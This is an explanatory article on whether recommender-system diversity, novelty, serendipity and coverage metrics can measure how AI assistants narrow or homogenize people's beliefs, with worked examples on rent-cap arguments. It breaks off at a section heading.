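# Can recommender-system diversity metrics measure how AI assistants affect what people believe?

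## What are these metrics, and why apply them to AI assistants?

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as films, books or news articles, for each user from a large catalogue. Researchers first judged these systems by their accuracy, meaning how well they predict what a user will like. In the 2000s they also began to score how varied, unfamiliar and surprising the suggestions are, and how much of the catalogue they draw on. These scores are called beyond-accuracy metrics. AI assistants, which are conversational systems built on large language models, now answer many of the questions that people used to take to a search engine or a news feed. If an assistant narrows what a person believes, or brings many people to believe the same things, a diversity metric might be able to detect it. It is far from obvious that it can, because the designers of these metrics were thinking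 mostly about books, films and groceries.

### What a recommender system does

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, formally describe the recommendation task using a set of users, a set of items, and a utility function *f*, where the number *f*(*u*, *i*) is how much item *i* is worth to user *u*. The system shows each user the items with the highest numbers, usually as a ranked list of fixed length.

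Nobody knows the true function, so the software estimates it from past behaviour. The data can be laid out as a table with one row per user and one column per film. Most cells are empty because most people have not seen most films, and the task is to fill them in. GroupLens, an influential news recommender from 1994, looked for users whose earlier ratings resembled a given user's and predicted that she would like what they had liked. Researchers call this collaborative filtering. Other systems compare the items themselves and suggest ones similar to the user's old favourites. Castells and Jannach remark that this gives people more of the same by design.

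To measure accuracy, a researcher hides some of the users' ratings, has the system predict them, and compares the predictions with the real ratings. If the system predicts four stars for a film that the user gave three, the error is one. The mean absolute error is the average size of these errors over all the hidden ratings. The root mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so large errors count more. Since the 2010s, researchers have mostly evaluated the ranked list of suggestions instead of predicted ratings, measuring how many of the top ten the user liked and how near the top those were. Both approaches treat a record of people's tastes as the truth and score a system by how well it agrees with that record.

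### Why accuracy was not enough

In 2004 Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues suggested in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* that accuracy might be close to a ceiling. New algorithms repeatedly had a mean absolute error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, and older ones did about as well when properly tuned. They suspected a "magic barrier" because people rate the same film differently at different times, which limits how accurately an algorithm can predict their ratings.

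Their other complaint, that an accurate recommendation can be useless, is more relevant here. A grocery shop's recommender could suggest bananas to every customer who has none in the basket, and it would nearly always be right, because nearly everybody buys bananas. But the suggestion would be useless, because the customer already knows about bananas and has usually decided against them today.

Researchers also looked at other qualities to score, such as coverage, which can mean the share of the catalogue that the system ever recommends to anyone. They separated novelty from serendipity. If a user has not heard of a film by her favourite director, the film is novel, though she would probably have found it on her own. A serendipitous recommendation would be a film by a director she does not know, which she turns out to love. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler,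 McNee and colleagues, 2005) added a score for variety within a single list. Its example was a reader who has bought many of Hermann Hesse's books and gets five more at the top of the list. Each is a good guess, but the list as a whole is poor for someone who also reads historical novels and travel books.

They then tested whether variety made people more satisfied. They re-ranked book recommendations to move up books on other topics, and 2,125 members of an online book-exchange community each judged one list of ten. Ratings of the individual books tended to fall as variety rose. But satisfaction with the whole list rose for one of the two algorithms, peaking at a moderate level of variety, and did not measurably change for the other. The increase was significant only at the ten percent level.

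*Being accurate is not enough* (2006) went further, calling the narrow focus on accuracy misguided and "detrimental to the field". *Beyond Accuracy* (Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach, 2010) still found that most evaluations looked only at predictive accuracy. A 2012 workshop preface by Amatriain, Castells and colleagues described rating error as by far the dominant test, even though the field broadly agreed that it was not enough.

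Diversity metrics were a response to the complaint that recommender systems gave users obvious or repetitive suggestions. To test whether variety helped, Ziegler and colleagues asked people how much they liked the list of recommendations. They had no reason to ask how the list affected people's beliefs.

### The filter bubble and its opposite

The political worry came from outside the field. Eli Pariser, an activist from the American advocacy group MoveOn.org, published *The Filter Bubble* in 2011. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract published by Outlook Business, he defines the bubble as the "unique universe of information" that the prediction engines behind personalised websites create for each of us. He thought three things about it were new: each person is alone in her bubble, whereas people who watch a golf channel share it with other golf viewers; she cannot see how the filter works;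 and she never chose it, whereas she might choose a partisan newspaper. He called the bubble "a centrifugal force, pulling us apart". The book opens with two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. One got news and the other got investment information (quoted in Bruns, 2019, *Filter bubble*).

Pariser also blamed accuracy metrics. In The Marginalian's 2011 interview *The Filter Bubble*, he complained that root mean squared error, which he mistakenly called an algorithm, made Netflix conservative, so that it recommended a film the user would give four stars over one equally likely to get five stars or one. The arithmetic supports his example. Predicting the average rating minimizes squared error, and the average of five and one is three, so the riskier film ranks below the four-star film.

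Bruns objects that Pariser never clearly defined "filter bubble", so later researchers supplied their own definitions, and their studies have reached conflicting results. One testable version is that what a personalised system shows a user becomes less diverse over time.

Pariser was startled to discover that Google no longer showed everyone the same "authoritative" results. With AI assistants, many critics fear instead that everyone will get much the same answers. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that a few models give millions of people the same completions, and so a shared stock of ideas. It attributes this partly to the fact that language models write by predicting likely next words, which favours common phrasings and viewpoints over rare ones. Training on human preferences may add to the effect,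 because developers collect judgements of which answers are better and in effect average them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that if 60% of the judges like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training pushes the model towards directness for everybody.

It is easy to run the two harms together, because people describe both as a loss of diversity. Suppose that four people look into a question on which there are four arguments worth knowing:

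| Situation | Arguments each person sees | Overlap between people | Arguments across the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees a different single argument | 1 | none | 4 |
| All see the same full answer | 4 | complete | 4 |
| All see the same thin answer | 1 | complete | 1 |

The number of arguments each person sees is a simple measure of individual diversity, and a fall in that number is called narrowing. As overlap grows, between-person diversity falls and people become more alike, which is homogenization. The last column shows aggregate diversity, the variety in everyone's exposure pooled together. In Pariser's bubbles, the four people see nothing in common, while with the shared full answer, each sees the whole debate. Both cases have the same pooled total, so a researcher who counted only the pool could not tell them apart. Reducing one harm may also increase the other, since sending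 everyone the same sources would break up the bubbles but make people more alike.

How a developer sets up an assistant partly determines which of the worries applies to it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who write with AI, and treats the setup as an explicit choice between one shared intermediary and a personalised one. Gârbacea, who argues for personalised assistants, concedes that they could produce stronger filter bubbles than today's recommenders, and describes the homogenization of opinion as an "opposite but related" risk.

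### From what a system can say to what people believe

Several things have to happen before a model's output can change public opinion. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether her city should cap rents.

1. The system can say various things. If a researcher put her question to it a thousand times and counted the different arguments in the replies, the result would be a measure of output diversity.
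2. One reply reaches her screen, with perhaps four arguments in it. Their variety is exposure diversity.
3. She takes in some of it. She may skim, remember two arguments, and have known one of them already.
4. She ends up believing something about rent caps, with some degree of confidence and some reasons she could give. A change in any of these is an epistemic effect.
5. Her belief joins everyone else's, and the population as a whole is more or less divided than before.

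A change at one step does not necessarily carry over to the next. A model that can produce a dozen arguments may still give nearly everyone the same four most likely ones. A reader can learn a new argument and reject it. If an assistant moved every reader five points towards the same side on a hundred-point scale, every reader's belief would change, but the differences between readers would stay the same.

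Much of the current dispute concerns the early steps. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar responses to open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found the evidence weaker than the original paper claimed, but left open whether the effect is real. We could not infer what readers believe from either conclusion. Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar thinking, at least in one setting. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that programmers' entries to contests on the data-science site Kaggle had become more alike in their literal code, but found no evidence that the approaches behind them had converged.

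Recommender metrics measure the first two steps. Coverage describes what a system offers across all its users, while the variety and novelty of a list describe what one user sees. Serendipity goes slightly further because it requires some sign that the user valued the item, but liking a film is different from accepting a claim. These metrics usually use item descriptions and records of clicks, purchases and ratings.

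Researchers could use these metrics to study what people believe in two ways. They could survey people and apply the formulas to the answers, since some of the formulas come from ecology and work on anything that can be sorted into categories. Or they could score the text people read and treat the result as a stand-in for its effect on their beliefs. Scoring text is much cheaper than surveying people, but researchers would need to justify using it as a stand-in.

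### How an assistant differs from a recommender

Even for measuring what appears on the screen, the metrics fit an assistant less well than a film service. A film service has a finite catalogue, and catalogue coverage is the fraction of it that the service recommends. That fraction has no denominator for a system that composes its own sentences, because nobody can list all the answers it might give.

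Assistants also don't usually return a ranked list. A standard diversity metric compares the items in a list pair by pair, but an assistant tends to return one continuous text, so researchers must first decide what counts as an item. They could use claims, arguments, viewpoints or sources, and the same answer may look varied by one of these measures and uniform by another. AI search is a partial exception, because its answers often include links that researchers can count much like recommendations.

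A bigger difference, to my mind's eye of the ordinary reader, lies in who does the arguing.

A recommender suggests articles for the user to read, whereas an assistant writes an answer, choosing which considerations to include and often weighing them. Gârbacea similarly argues that personalised language models mediate the analysis and synthesis of information as well as its discovery. Two replies about rent caps might contain the same four arguments but reach opposite conclusions. A count of arguments would score them equally, though they could easily push a reader in different directions.

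The user also has more control with an assistant than with a recommender. Castells and Jannach describe recommendation as retrieval with an implicit query, in which the system infers what someone wants from her history and typically makes suggestions she didn't ask for. An assistant mostly responds to questions. Someone who types "why are rent caps a bad idea?" will probably get a one-sided reply, but she can then ask what a supporter would say. A narrow conversation may therefore reflect the system, the person or both, and a score based on the transcript alone cannot distinguish these cases.

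### Two kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept in its name. A spelling test would have poor construct validity as a measure of "writing ability", because a pupil can spell perfectly and write badly. Ziegler and colleagues noticed a small problem of this kind in their own diversity score, which relied on Amazon's subject categories. Some categories grouped authors by the first letter of their surname, so two science-fiction writers could count as more similar merely because both surnames began with G.

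Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts the outcome it stands in for. A driving test has it if people who do well on the test later have fewer accidents. For a diversity metric on AI assistants, the outcome would be a change in belief, and a metric could measure the variety of an answer perfectly and still fail to predict that change. Recommender research gives some reason for caution, since Castells and Jannach report that results on stored data often correlate weakly, or not at all, with results from live tests on users. Those live tests typically measure clicks, sales or whether customers stay, which a company can read from its own logs. Beliefs aren't recorded in such logs, so researchers have to ask people about them.

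## How are diversity, novelty and serendipity calculated?

Most beyond-accuracy metrics are short enough to calculate by hand for a small example. Some describe one person's recommendations, some describe everyone's recommendations pooled together, and some compare one person's recommendations with another's. The metrics also need different inputs, and an assistant lacks several that a film service has.

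Suppose people ask an assistant about rent caps, and its answers draw on four claims. Claim A is that caps discourage building, and claim B is that they lead landlords to skimp on repairs. Claim C is that caps protect tenants from sudden rent increases, and claim D is that they let families stay near their jobs and schools.

### Variety within one list

Intra-list diversity is the average distance between the items in a list. For a list *R* of *n* items,

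ILD(*R*) = Σ *d*(*i*, *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items. The distance *d*(*i*, *j*) usually lies between 0, for identical items, and 1, for items with nothing in common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, call this the most widely used definition of diversity within a list.

Suppose the two objections, A and B, are 0.2 apart, the two defences, C and D, are also 0.2 apart, and each objection is 0.8 from each defence. An answer with only A and B scores 0.2. An answer with all four claims has two pairs at 0.2 and four at 0.8, so it scores their average, 0.6.

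Because the metric is an average, it does not measure how many items a list contains. An answer with only A and C scores 0.8, which is higher than the full answer's score. If a researcher treated all four claims as completely different, every answer with two or more claims would score 1. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter variant that uses the smallest distance in the list instead of the average. By that measure, the full answer scores 0.2, because A and B are close to each other.

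The result depends heavily on the distance function. Researchers have compared items by their descriptions, by their ratings and by their audiences. *Tag-Aware Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhang, 2012) calculates the similarity of two items by dividing the number of people who have collected both by the square root of the product of their audience sizes. If 100 people have one film, 400 have another and 80 have both, the similarity is 80/200, or 0.4. This works well enough for films, but a newspaper column for rent caps and one against them would count as nearly identical if the same people read both.

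### Novelty

The usual measure of novelty is how few people already have an item. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, borrow a quantity from information theory called self-information, or surprisal. If a share *p* of users have collected item *i*, then

novelty(*i*) = −log₂ *p*

and the unit is the bit. An item that everybody has scores 0, and each halving of the audience adds one bit. If the assistant has shown a claim to half of its users, the claim's novelty is 1 bit. If it has shown the claim to one user in sixteen, the novelty is 4 bits, because sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times. The novelty of a list is the average over its items, so an answer with both claims scores 2.5 bits.

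A simpler alternative is 1 − *p*, the chance that a randomly chosen user has not come across the item. It gives 0.5 and about 0.94 for the same two claims. In *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, Vargas and Castells suggest the logarithm for researchers who want to emphasise very rare items.

Novelty scores for different kinds of item are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues had data on films, music and web bookmarks. The twenty most popular items of each kind had an average audience of 31.7% of users for films, 7.2% for music and 5.6% for bookmarks. Items with audiences of those sizes would have novelty scores of 1.7, 3.8 and 4.2 bits. A system that recommended only the most popular items would therefore get a much higher novelty score for bookmarks than for films.

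Popularity is also a poor measure of what is new to a particular person. Vargas and Castells therefore describe a second kind of novelty, the distance between an item and the things in the user's history. They use distance because the system has only a partial record of what the user has seen, and because something can be new to the user without being very new. Their example is the film *Rocky V*, which is not very new to someone who has watched the first four. If the researcher measures distance from the other items in the list instead of from the user's history, the same formula gives intra-list diversity.

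Both kinds of novelty can take account of whether the user wants the item and how likely she is to see it. One formula in WarpRec's *Novelty* documentation multiplies each item's surprisal by its relevance and divides by log₂(*k* + 1), where *k* is the item's position in the list. The first item gets full weight, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5. The formula then adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. If the two claims with 1 and 4 bits are both relevant, the answer scores 2.2 bits when the familiar one comes first and 2.8 bits when the rare one does.

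### Serendipity

Serendipity metrics need a picture of what the user would have expected. Ge and colleagues get one from a deliberately simple recommender, which they call a primitive prediction model. They remove everything that the simple model also recommends, then ask what fraction of the remaining items the user finds useful:

serendipity = (useful unexpected items) / (all unexpected items)

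Suppose a system recommends ten films, and six of them are also on a list of best-sellers. If the user likes three of the other four, serendipity is 3/4, or 0.75. A system that recommended nine best-sellers and one other film that she liked would get the maximum score of 1, although it surprised her only once. Dividing by all ten recommendations would give 0.3 for the first system and 0.1 for the second.

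This version treats an item as either expected or unexpected. A graded version uses distance instead. Castells and Jannach define unexpectedness as the distance between a list and a set of expected items, *E*, and suggest measuring serendipity by counting only the items that are relevant to the user. One way to write this is

serendipity(*R*) = (1/*n*) Σ rel(*i*) × *d*(*i*, *E*)

where rel(*i*) is 1 if the user finds item *i* relevant and 0 if not, and *d*(*i*, *E*) is the distance from *i* to the nearest expected item. Suppose the obvious answer about rent caps contains only claim A, and the assistant gives B and C. If the reader finds both useful, the score is (0.2 + 0.8)/2, or 0.5. If she finds only B useful, it drops to 0.1.

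Researchers agree more on the components of serendipity than on how to calculate them. *Uncovering Recommendation Serendipity with Objective Data-driven Factor Investigation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 articles and found that unexpectedness and relevance were the most common components, but that unexpectedness was defined in six ways. Two definitions are based on randomness or low popularity, regardless of the individual user. The other four are based on distance from the user, a primitive model, the user's profile or the user's reaction. Some articles call an item novel because few people have interacted with it, while others call the same item unexpected. It is therefore safer to compare studies by their formulas than by the names of their metrics.

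### Coverage and concentration

Catalogue coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list, describes the system as a whole. If *R*₁ to *R*ₘ are the lists that the system produced during a study, and *I* is the catalogue, then

coverage = |*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₘ| / |*I*|

Counting more recommendation lists can only raise coverage, so Ge and colleagues recommend checking how many lists it takes before coverage levels off. They also propose a weighted version that replaces the catalogue with the items that would have been useful to recommend. A shop is then not penalised for failing to recommend DVDs to people looking for CDs.

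Coverage counts an item the same whether the system recommends it once or a million times. Wu and colleagues give an example in which two systems each recommend ten items from three categories. System 1 splits them 8, 1 and 1, and System 2 splits them 4, 3 and 3. Both cover all three categories, but System 1's recommendations are much more concentrated.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures this concentration. If *eᵢ* is the number of times the system recommends item *i*, *ē* is the average of those numbers, and there are *n* items, then

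Gini = Σ |*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*| / (2*n*²*ē*)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. It is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and rises as a few items take over, so a lower value means more diversity. System 1 scores 0.47 and System 2 scores 0.07.

Published values are not always comparable, because formulas differ. The formula in Zhao and colleagues' survey gives results larger by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), which would make these scores 0.70 and 0.10. The difference is negligible for ten thousand films but matters for a handful of claims about rent caps.

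Shannon entropy treats the same information differently. If *pᵢ* is the share of recommendations that go to item *i*,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain we would be about an item drawn at random from the recommendations. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions we would need to identify the item. The entropy is 0.92 bits for System 1 and 1.57 bits for System 2.

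### The effective number

A diversity of 0.92 bits is hard to interpret. Jost's *Entropy and diversity*, an ecologist's argument about how to count species, explains why entropy misleads people. A forest with sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse, in the ordinary sense, as a forest with eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Jost compares entropy to the radius of a sphere, which increases with the volume, but an engineer who used one in place of the other would get dangerous results.

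Jost's remedy is to ask how many equally common species would produce the same entropy. The answer is the effective number,

*D* = 2^*H*

or, if the entropy uses natural logarithms, its exponential, exp(*H*). The two forests now score sixteen and eight. System 1 has an effective number of 1.9 categories and System 2 has 3.0. System 1 nominally offers three categories, but it is about as varied as a system that divides its recommendations evenly between two.

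This is one member of a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

*D_q* = (Σ *pᵢ^q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The setting *q* controls how much the rare categories count. At *q* = 0 the formula counts categories, so System 1 scores 3. At *q* = 2 common categories dominate, and it scores 1.5. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but its values approach exp(*H*) as *q* approaches 1. Jost prefers *q* = 1 because it weights each category by its frequency, favouring neither the rare nor the common ones.

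*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists two shortcomings of Hill numbers outside ecology: they assume that we know how common each category is, and they ignore similarity between categories. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) addresses the second by replacing each item's share with the average similarity between that item and everything in the collection, itself included. An answer split equally between two completely different claims then has an effective number of 2. If the claims are 0.8 similar, like A and B, the effective number is only 1.1.

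This version corrects the odd ranking that intra-list diversity gave the rent-cap answers. If similarity is one minus distance, the effective number is 1.7 for the answer with only A and C, and 1.8 for the full answer. The full answer now ranks slightly higher because the measure depends on the number of claims as well as the distances between them.

### Two readers and four claims

The effective number is especially useful for separating individual, between-person and aggregate diversity. Ecologists make the same split when they compare several forests, with the average diversity within a forest as the individual figure. Jost shows that for *q* = 1 the three are linked by multiplication:

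individual × between-person = aggregate

Between-person diversity is therefore the aggregate effective number divided by the individual effective number. With *N* equally weighted readers, it ranges from 1, if they all see the same things in the same proportions, to *N*, if no two of them see anything in common. It can be read as the effective number of distinct readers. For example, it is 2 if a thousand people are split into two equal groups, where everyone in a group sees the same claims and the groups have no claims in common.

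A simpler measure compares two users' lists directly. Zhou and colleagues define the distance between two lists of length *L* with *s* items in common as

*h* = 1 − *s*/*L*

and average it over all pairs of users. Identical lists score 0 and lists with no shared items score 1. They call this personalisation, but a system can score above zero without tailoring anything to anybody's taste. Their crudest method recommended the most popular items to everyone, and its lists still differed because it skipped items that each user already had.

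Now let two readers, X and Y, meet claims from the set A to D, and treat the four claims as completely different.

| | Case 1: X sees A and B, Y sees C and D | Case 2: both see all four | Case 3: both see only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effective number | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Aggregate effective number | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Between-person (aggregate ÷ individual) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between the two lists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
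| Coverage of the four claims | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In case 1, each reader sees two equally prominent claims, so the individual number is 2. The pool contains four claims, each with a quarter of the exposure, so the aggregate number is 4. Dividing 4 by 2 gives two distinct readers. In case 3, the pool contains only A and B, and the two readers count as one.

No single row has a different value for each of the three cases. The individual number is the same in cases 1 and 3, although the readers in case 1 have nothing in common and those in case 3 see exactly the same things. The aggregate number and coverage are the same in cases 1 and 2. The between-person number and the distance between lists are the same in cases 2 and 3, where the readers are equally alike but know very different amounts. Any two of the first three rows are enough to separate the cases, and the third can be calculated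 from those two.

If an assistant moved people from case 2 to case 3, each of them would see less, but they would be no more alike than before. Moving them from case 1 to case 3 would make them more alike without narrowing what each of them saw. Moving them from case 1 to case 2 would also make them more alike, but each of them would see more, which many people would welcome. A study that reported only the distance between lists couldn't distinguish the last two changes, because the distance would fall from 1 to 0 in both.

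When people see different amounts, the order of the steps matters. Jost's procedure is to average their entropies first and then convert the result to an effective number. Suppose X reads one article and Y reads a hundred others, giving each equal attention. If the two readers count equally, the effective number for the pool is 20, because X's single article takes up half of it. Averaging the entropies first gives an individual number of 10. Dividing 20 by 10 gives a between-person number of 2, which is correct for two people with nothing in common. Averaging their effective numbers instead would give 50.5, and dividing 20 by 50.5 gives 0.4 distinct readers, which makes no sense.

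Dividing entropies instead of effective numbers is also misleading. Jost imagines fifty equally common bird species in Costa Rica and fifty different ones in Indonesia. The two places share no species, yet their average entropy is 85% of the pooled entropy, which looks like strong similarity. With effective numbers, the ratio is 50%, the lowest possible value for two places.

Jost found the same problem in real data on butterflies in a South American rainforest, where the typical species was over thirty times more common in one layer (canopy or undergrowth) than in the other. A ratio of raw diversity indices gave the two layers a similarity of 95%, while effective numbers gave 59%. A researcher who used raw indices to compare two people's reading could easily conclude that they read much the same things when their reading hardly overlapped.

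Reeve and colleagues report that ecologists have not agreed on the best way to divide diversity into these parts. But there is a good argument for using *q* = 1 because, according to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), it is the only measure that meets the standard requirements and also splits into independent parts within and between groups. Independence matters because a change in how much each person sees should not automatically change the measure of how alike people are.

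### What an assistant would have to supply

A film service has most of these inputs in its database. For an assistant, somebody has to construct them:

| Metric | What a recommender uses | What an assistant would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity | A list and a distance between items | An answer divided into claims, viewpoints or sources, and a distance between them |
| Novelty by popularity | The share of users who already have each item | The share of people who already know each claim, or the share of answers that contain it |
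| Personal novelty | The user's history and a distance function | A record of what this person has already read or knows, and a distance between claims |
| Serendipity | A simple baseline and a relevance judgement | An obvious answer, such as the first search result, and the reader's view of which claims were useful |
| Catalogue coverage | The full catalogue | A reference list of claims on the question |
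| Gini, entropy and effective number | A count of how often each item appears | A count of how often each claim appears across many answers |
| List overlap and between-person diversity | The lists of several users | The answers that several people received, and a rule for when two passages make the same claim |

Dividing an answer into claims is probably the most consequential step. One researcher might count "caps discourage building and investment" as one claim, and another might count two. Jost points out that splitting every species into two equal groups doubles the effective number. The same would happen with claims, so two teams could report very different individual diversity for the same answers. The between-person number is safer because a uniform split doubles both the individual and the aggregate figures and leaves their ratio unchanged, though real coders would not split every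 claim so evenly.

Researchers also have to decide what share of an answer to assign to each claim. An assistant might give three paragraphs to the objections to rent caps and half a sentence to the defence. That answer looks balanced if every claim counts once, but lopsided if claims count by length. For a whole system, researchers have to estimate the shares from a sample of answers and correct statistically for the rare claims that a small sample will miss.

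The reference list for coverage could come from a panel of experts or a published review of the debate. The measure would then be close to Ge and colleagues' weighted coverage, with the useful claims in the denominator. The score would depend on which experts or review the researchers chose.

A claim's novelty can differ greatly depending on whether researchers count answers or survey the public. Suppose an assistant includes a claim in every answer about rent caps, but hardly anyone had heard it before. Counting answers would give the claim a novelty of 0 bits, while a survey might give it 4 bits. The survey is closer to measuring what people learn. Under the logarithmic formula, a claim with a count of zero has infinite novelty. A film service can exclude films that nobody has watched, but an assistant can produce a claim that nobody has made before, so researchers would need to set a maximum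 novelty score.

Relevance is harder to carry over from films to claims, because for films it mostly means that the user liked the item. A reader may dislike a claim because it is a good objection to something she believes. If researchers measured relevance by thumbs-up ratings, the serendipity score would favour welcome surprises over unwelcome ones.

Ge and colleagues suggest a test for music recommendations that might transfer better to AI assistants. A listener would hear up to thirty seconds of each recommended song, without its title or artist, and say whether she already knew it and whether she liked it. Similarly, a researcher could show a reader each claim from an assistant's answer and ask whether she had seen it before and whether it helped her think about the question. Asking whether she had seen it would show directly if the claim was new to her, which can't be established from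 a popularity count or a chat log.

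## Do the metrics measure what they are named after?

In ordinary use, "diversity", "novelty" and "serendipity" describe how people experience things, such as whether a list seems varied, a film is new to them or a discovery surprises them. The formulas use catalogue data instead, so the obvious test of construct validity is to ask people how they perceive the recommendations and compare their answers with the scores. Recommender researchers have seldom done this. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach point out in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations* (2022) that most studies assume their diversity metric matches what users perceive, and may have chosen it only because the item data were available.

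### Computed and perceived diversity

In an early test, part of their book study, Ziegler and colleagues asked readers to rate on a five-point scale whether the list reflected a broad or a narrow range of their interests. For one of the two algorithms, the perceived range kept rising as the lists became more varied. For the other, it rose to about 3.2 at the mildest diversification setting in the survey and then barely moved, although the computed diversity kept increasing. Ziegler and colleagues suspected people stop noticing extra variety beyond some point. They also thought readers who disliked the individual books might have marked down the whole list.

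Jesse and colleagues tested the intra-list formula more directly. They showed 531 people lists of seven films or recipes and asked them to rate each list's diversity from 1 to 5. They calculated the items' similarity in two ways. The first used rating vectors, which are strings of numbers that an algorithm learns from users' ratings, so that items with similar appeal get similar numbers. The second used descriptions, meaning genres for films, and ingredients and cooking directions for recipes. The table gives the average perceived diversity of three lists in each test.

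| Items and similarity function | People | Most varied list by the formula | Middle list | Least varied list | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, rating vectors | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Recipes, rating vectors | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 | No |
| Films, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 | No |
| Recipes, ingredients and directions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 | Yes |

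Rating vectors matched people's judgments of variety for films, and descriptions did so for recipes, but neither measure worked for both. Genre did not clearly match judgments of the films, which is odd because participants mentioned it more than anything else when they explained those judgments. But only 55 people took the genre test, and their ratings leaned in the expected direction, so genre may be a weak measure rather than a useless one. Even in the two successful tests, people could tell the least varied list from the others but could not tell the middle list from the most varied.

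For films with rating vectors, the rank correlation between computed similarity and perceived diversity was −0.39 (negative because similar items make a list less diverse). This moderate correlation is probably due in part to a list made up entirely of Batman films, which the researchers deliberately included as an extreme case.

Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, had people order side-by-side lists of films or books by how diverse they seemed. People usually noticed large differences in computed diversity, but not small ones, and they often disagreed with the metrics even in the clearest cases. They generally saw lists diversified by genre or plot as more varied than lists diversified by user ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the film results above. The results may differ because Dokoupil and colleagues built the lists around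 each participant's tastes, while Jesse and colleagues used fixed lists.

How well diversity metrics match perceived diversity may also depend on the audience. *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music* (2021) examined how well the features of tracks and artists capture the diversity that listeners perceive. According to Jesse and colleagues' summary, the metrics matched perceptions best among 18- to 35-year-olds from Western, educated societies.

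This problem carries over to AI assistants and is probably worse there. Of the items researchers have tested, news is closest to what an assistant writes. Starke and colleagues (2021), whose work Jesse and colleagues review, compared functions that measure how similar news articles are by their titles, body text or images. Body text came closest to human judgement, but all the functions matched it much less well than those for films and recipes.

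### The order of the items

Shuffling a list doesn't change its intra-list diversity, but it may change people's impressions of the list. In *Effects of the Placement of Diverse Items in Recommendation Lists* (2012), Ge, Jannach and colleagues showed four lists of twelve films each to 52 students and researchers in a computer science department. Three of the lists included four films from outside the main genre. These films were grouped at the bottom of the action list, grouped in the middle of the romance list, and placed at every third position in the comedy list. The animation list had no films from other genres.

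Each person's ratings ranked the four lists from 1 (least diverse) to 4 (most diverse). The average rank was 3.13 for the list with four films from other genres at the bottom, 2.64 with those films spread out, 2.56 with none, and 1.68 with them in the middle. So the list with the four films in the middle seemed less diverse than the list with none. Ge and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped reading when they reached those films.

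The design has a serious flaw because each arrangement used a different genre, and people might just find romance lists less varied than animation lists. Jesse and colleagues avoided this by reordering the same items, and they found no effect of order. But their lists had only seven items, which are easier to take in at a glance, so this result does not rule out an effect in longer lists.

Order could matter for an assistant's answer too, since a reader may stop after the first paragraph. Some formulas already give less weight to items further down. If the 2012 result is right, that would be the wrong correction, because the list with the outsiders at the bottom seemed the most diverse.

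### Why random suggestions score well

Castells and Jannach point out that a system that picks items at random will usually get very high scores for diversity and novelty, even though few of its suggestions suit the user. Suppose a service has 10,000 films and shows each of 1,000 users ten films at random. Each film has a 99.9% chance of being absent from any one list, and so about a 37% chance of being absent from all of them. Catalogue coverage, the share of films that appear in at least one list, will therefore be about 63%. If the service recommended the same ten excellent films to everyone, coverage would be 0.1%. The random films will also be unlike each other, and most will be obscure, because most films in a large catalogue are.

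The scores are correct in the sense that the suggestions are varied, and random suggestions may even diversify what people buy. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two experiments in which Matt and colleagues randomly assigned shoppers to different recommenders. In the second, random suggestions increased the diversity of sales across the system. Collaborative filtering reduced it, but had increased it in the first experiment, which took place in an online music store. However, people who ask for diversity usually mean variety among things worth having.

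The same trick works on an assistant's answer. The full answer about rent caps had an intra-list diversity of 0.6. If the assistant adds that the word "rent" comes from Old French, and this fifth claim counts as completely different from the other four, the score rises to 0.76.

One remedy is to count only relevant items. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (Liu, Reiner and colleagues, 2019) proposes "correct coverage", the share of the catalogue that the system recommends and at least one user clicks. Suppose the catalogue has 200 films. Service P recommends 100 of them and users click on 20, while service Q recommends 40 and users click on 30. P has higher coverage (50% against 20%), but Q has higher correct coverage (15% against 10%) because it better predicts what people will click. Correct coverage therefore partly measures accuracy,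 which diversity metrics were supposed to supplement.

A relevance term also depends on which items people had a chance to click. Liu and colleagues observe that when researchers use old data, users may never have heard of the less popular items and so could not have clicked on them. The relevance term then treats many unfamiliar items as irrelevant, even though a novelty or coverage score should reward them.

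For an assistant, a better filter would be whether a claim is true and relevant to the question. An expert can judge both without knowing whether the reader likes the claim.

### Popularity and what a person already knows

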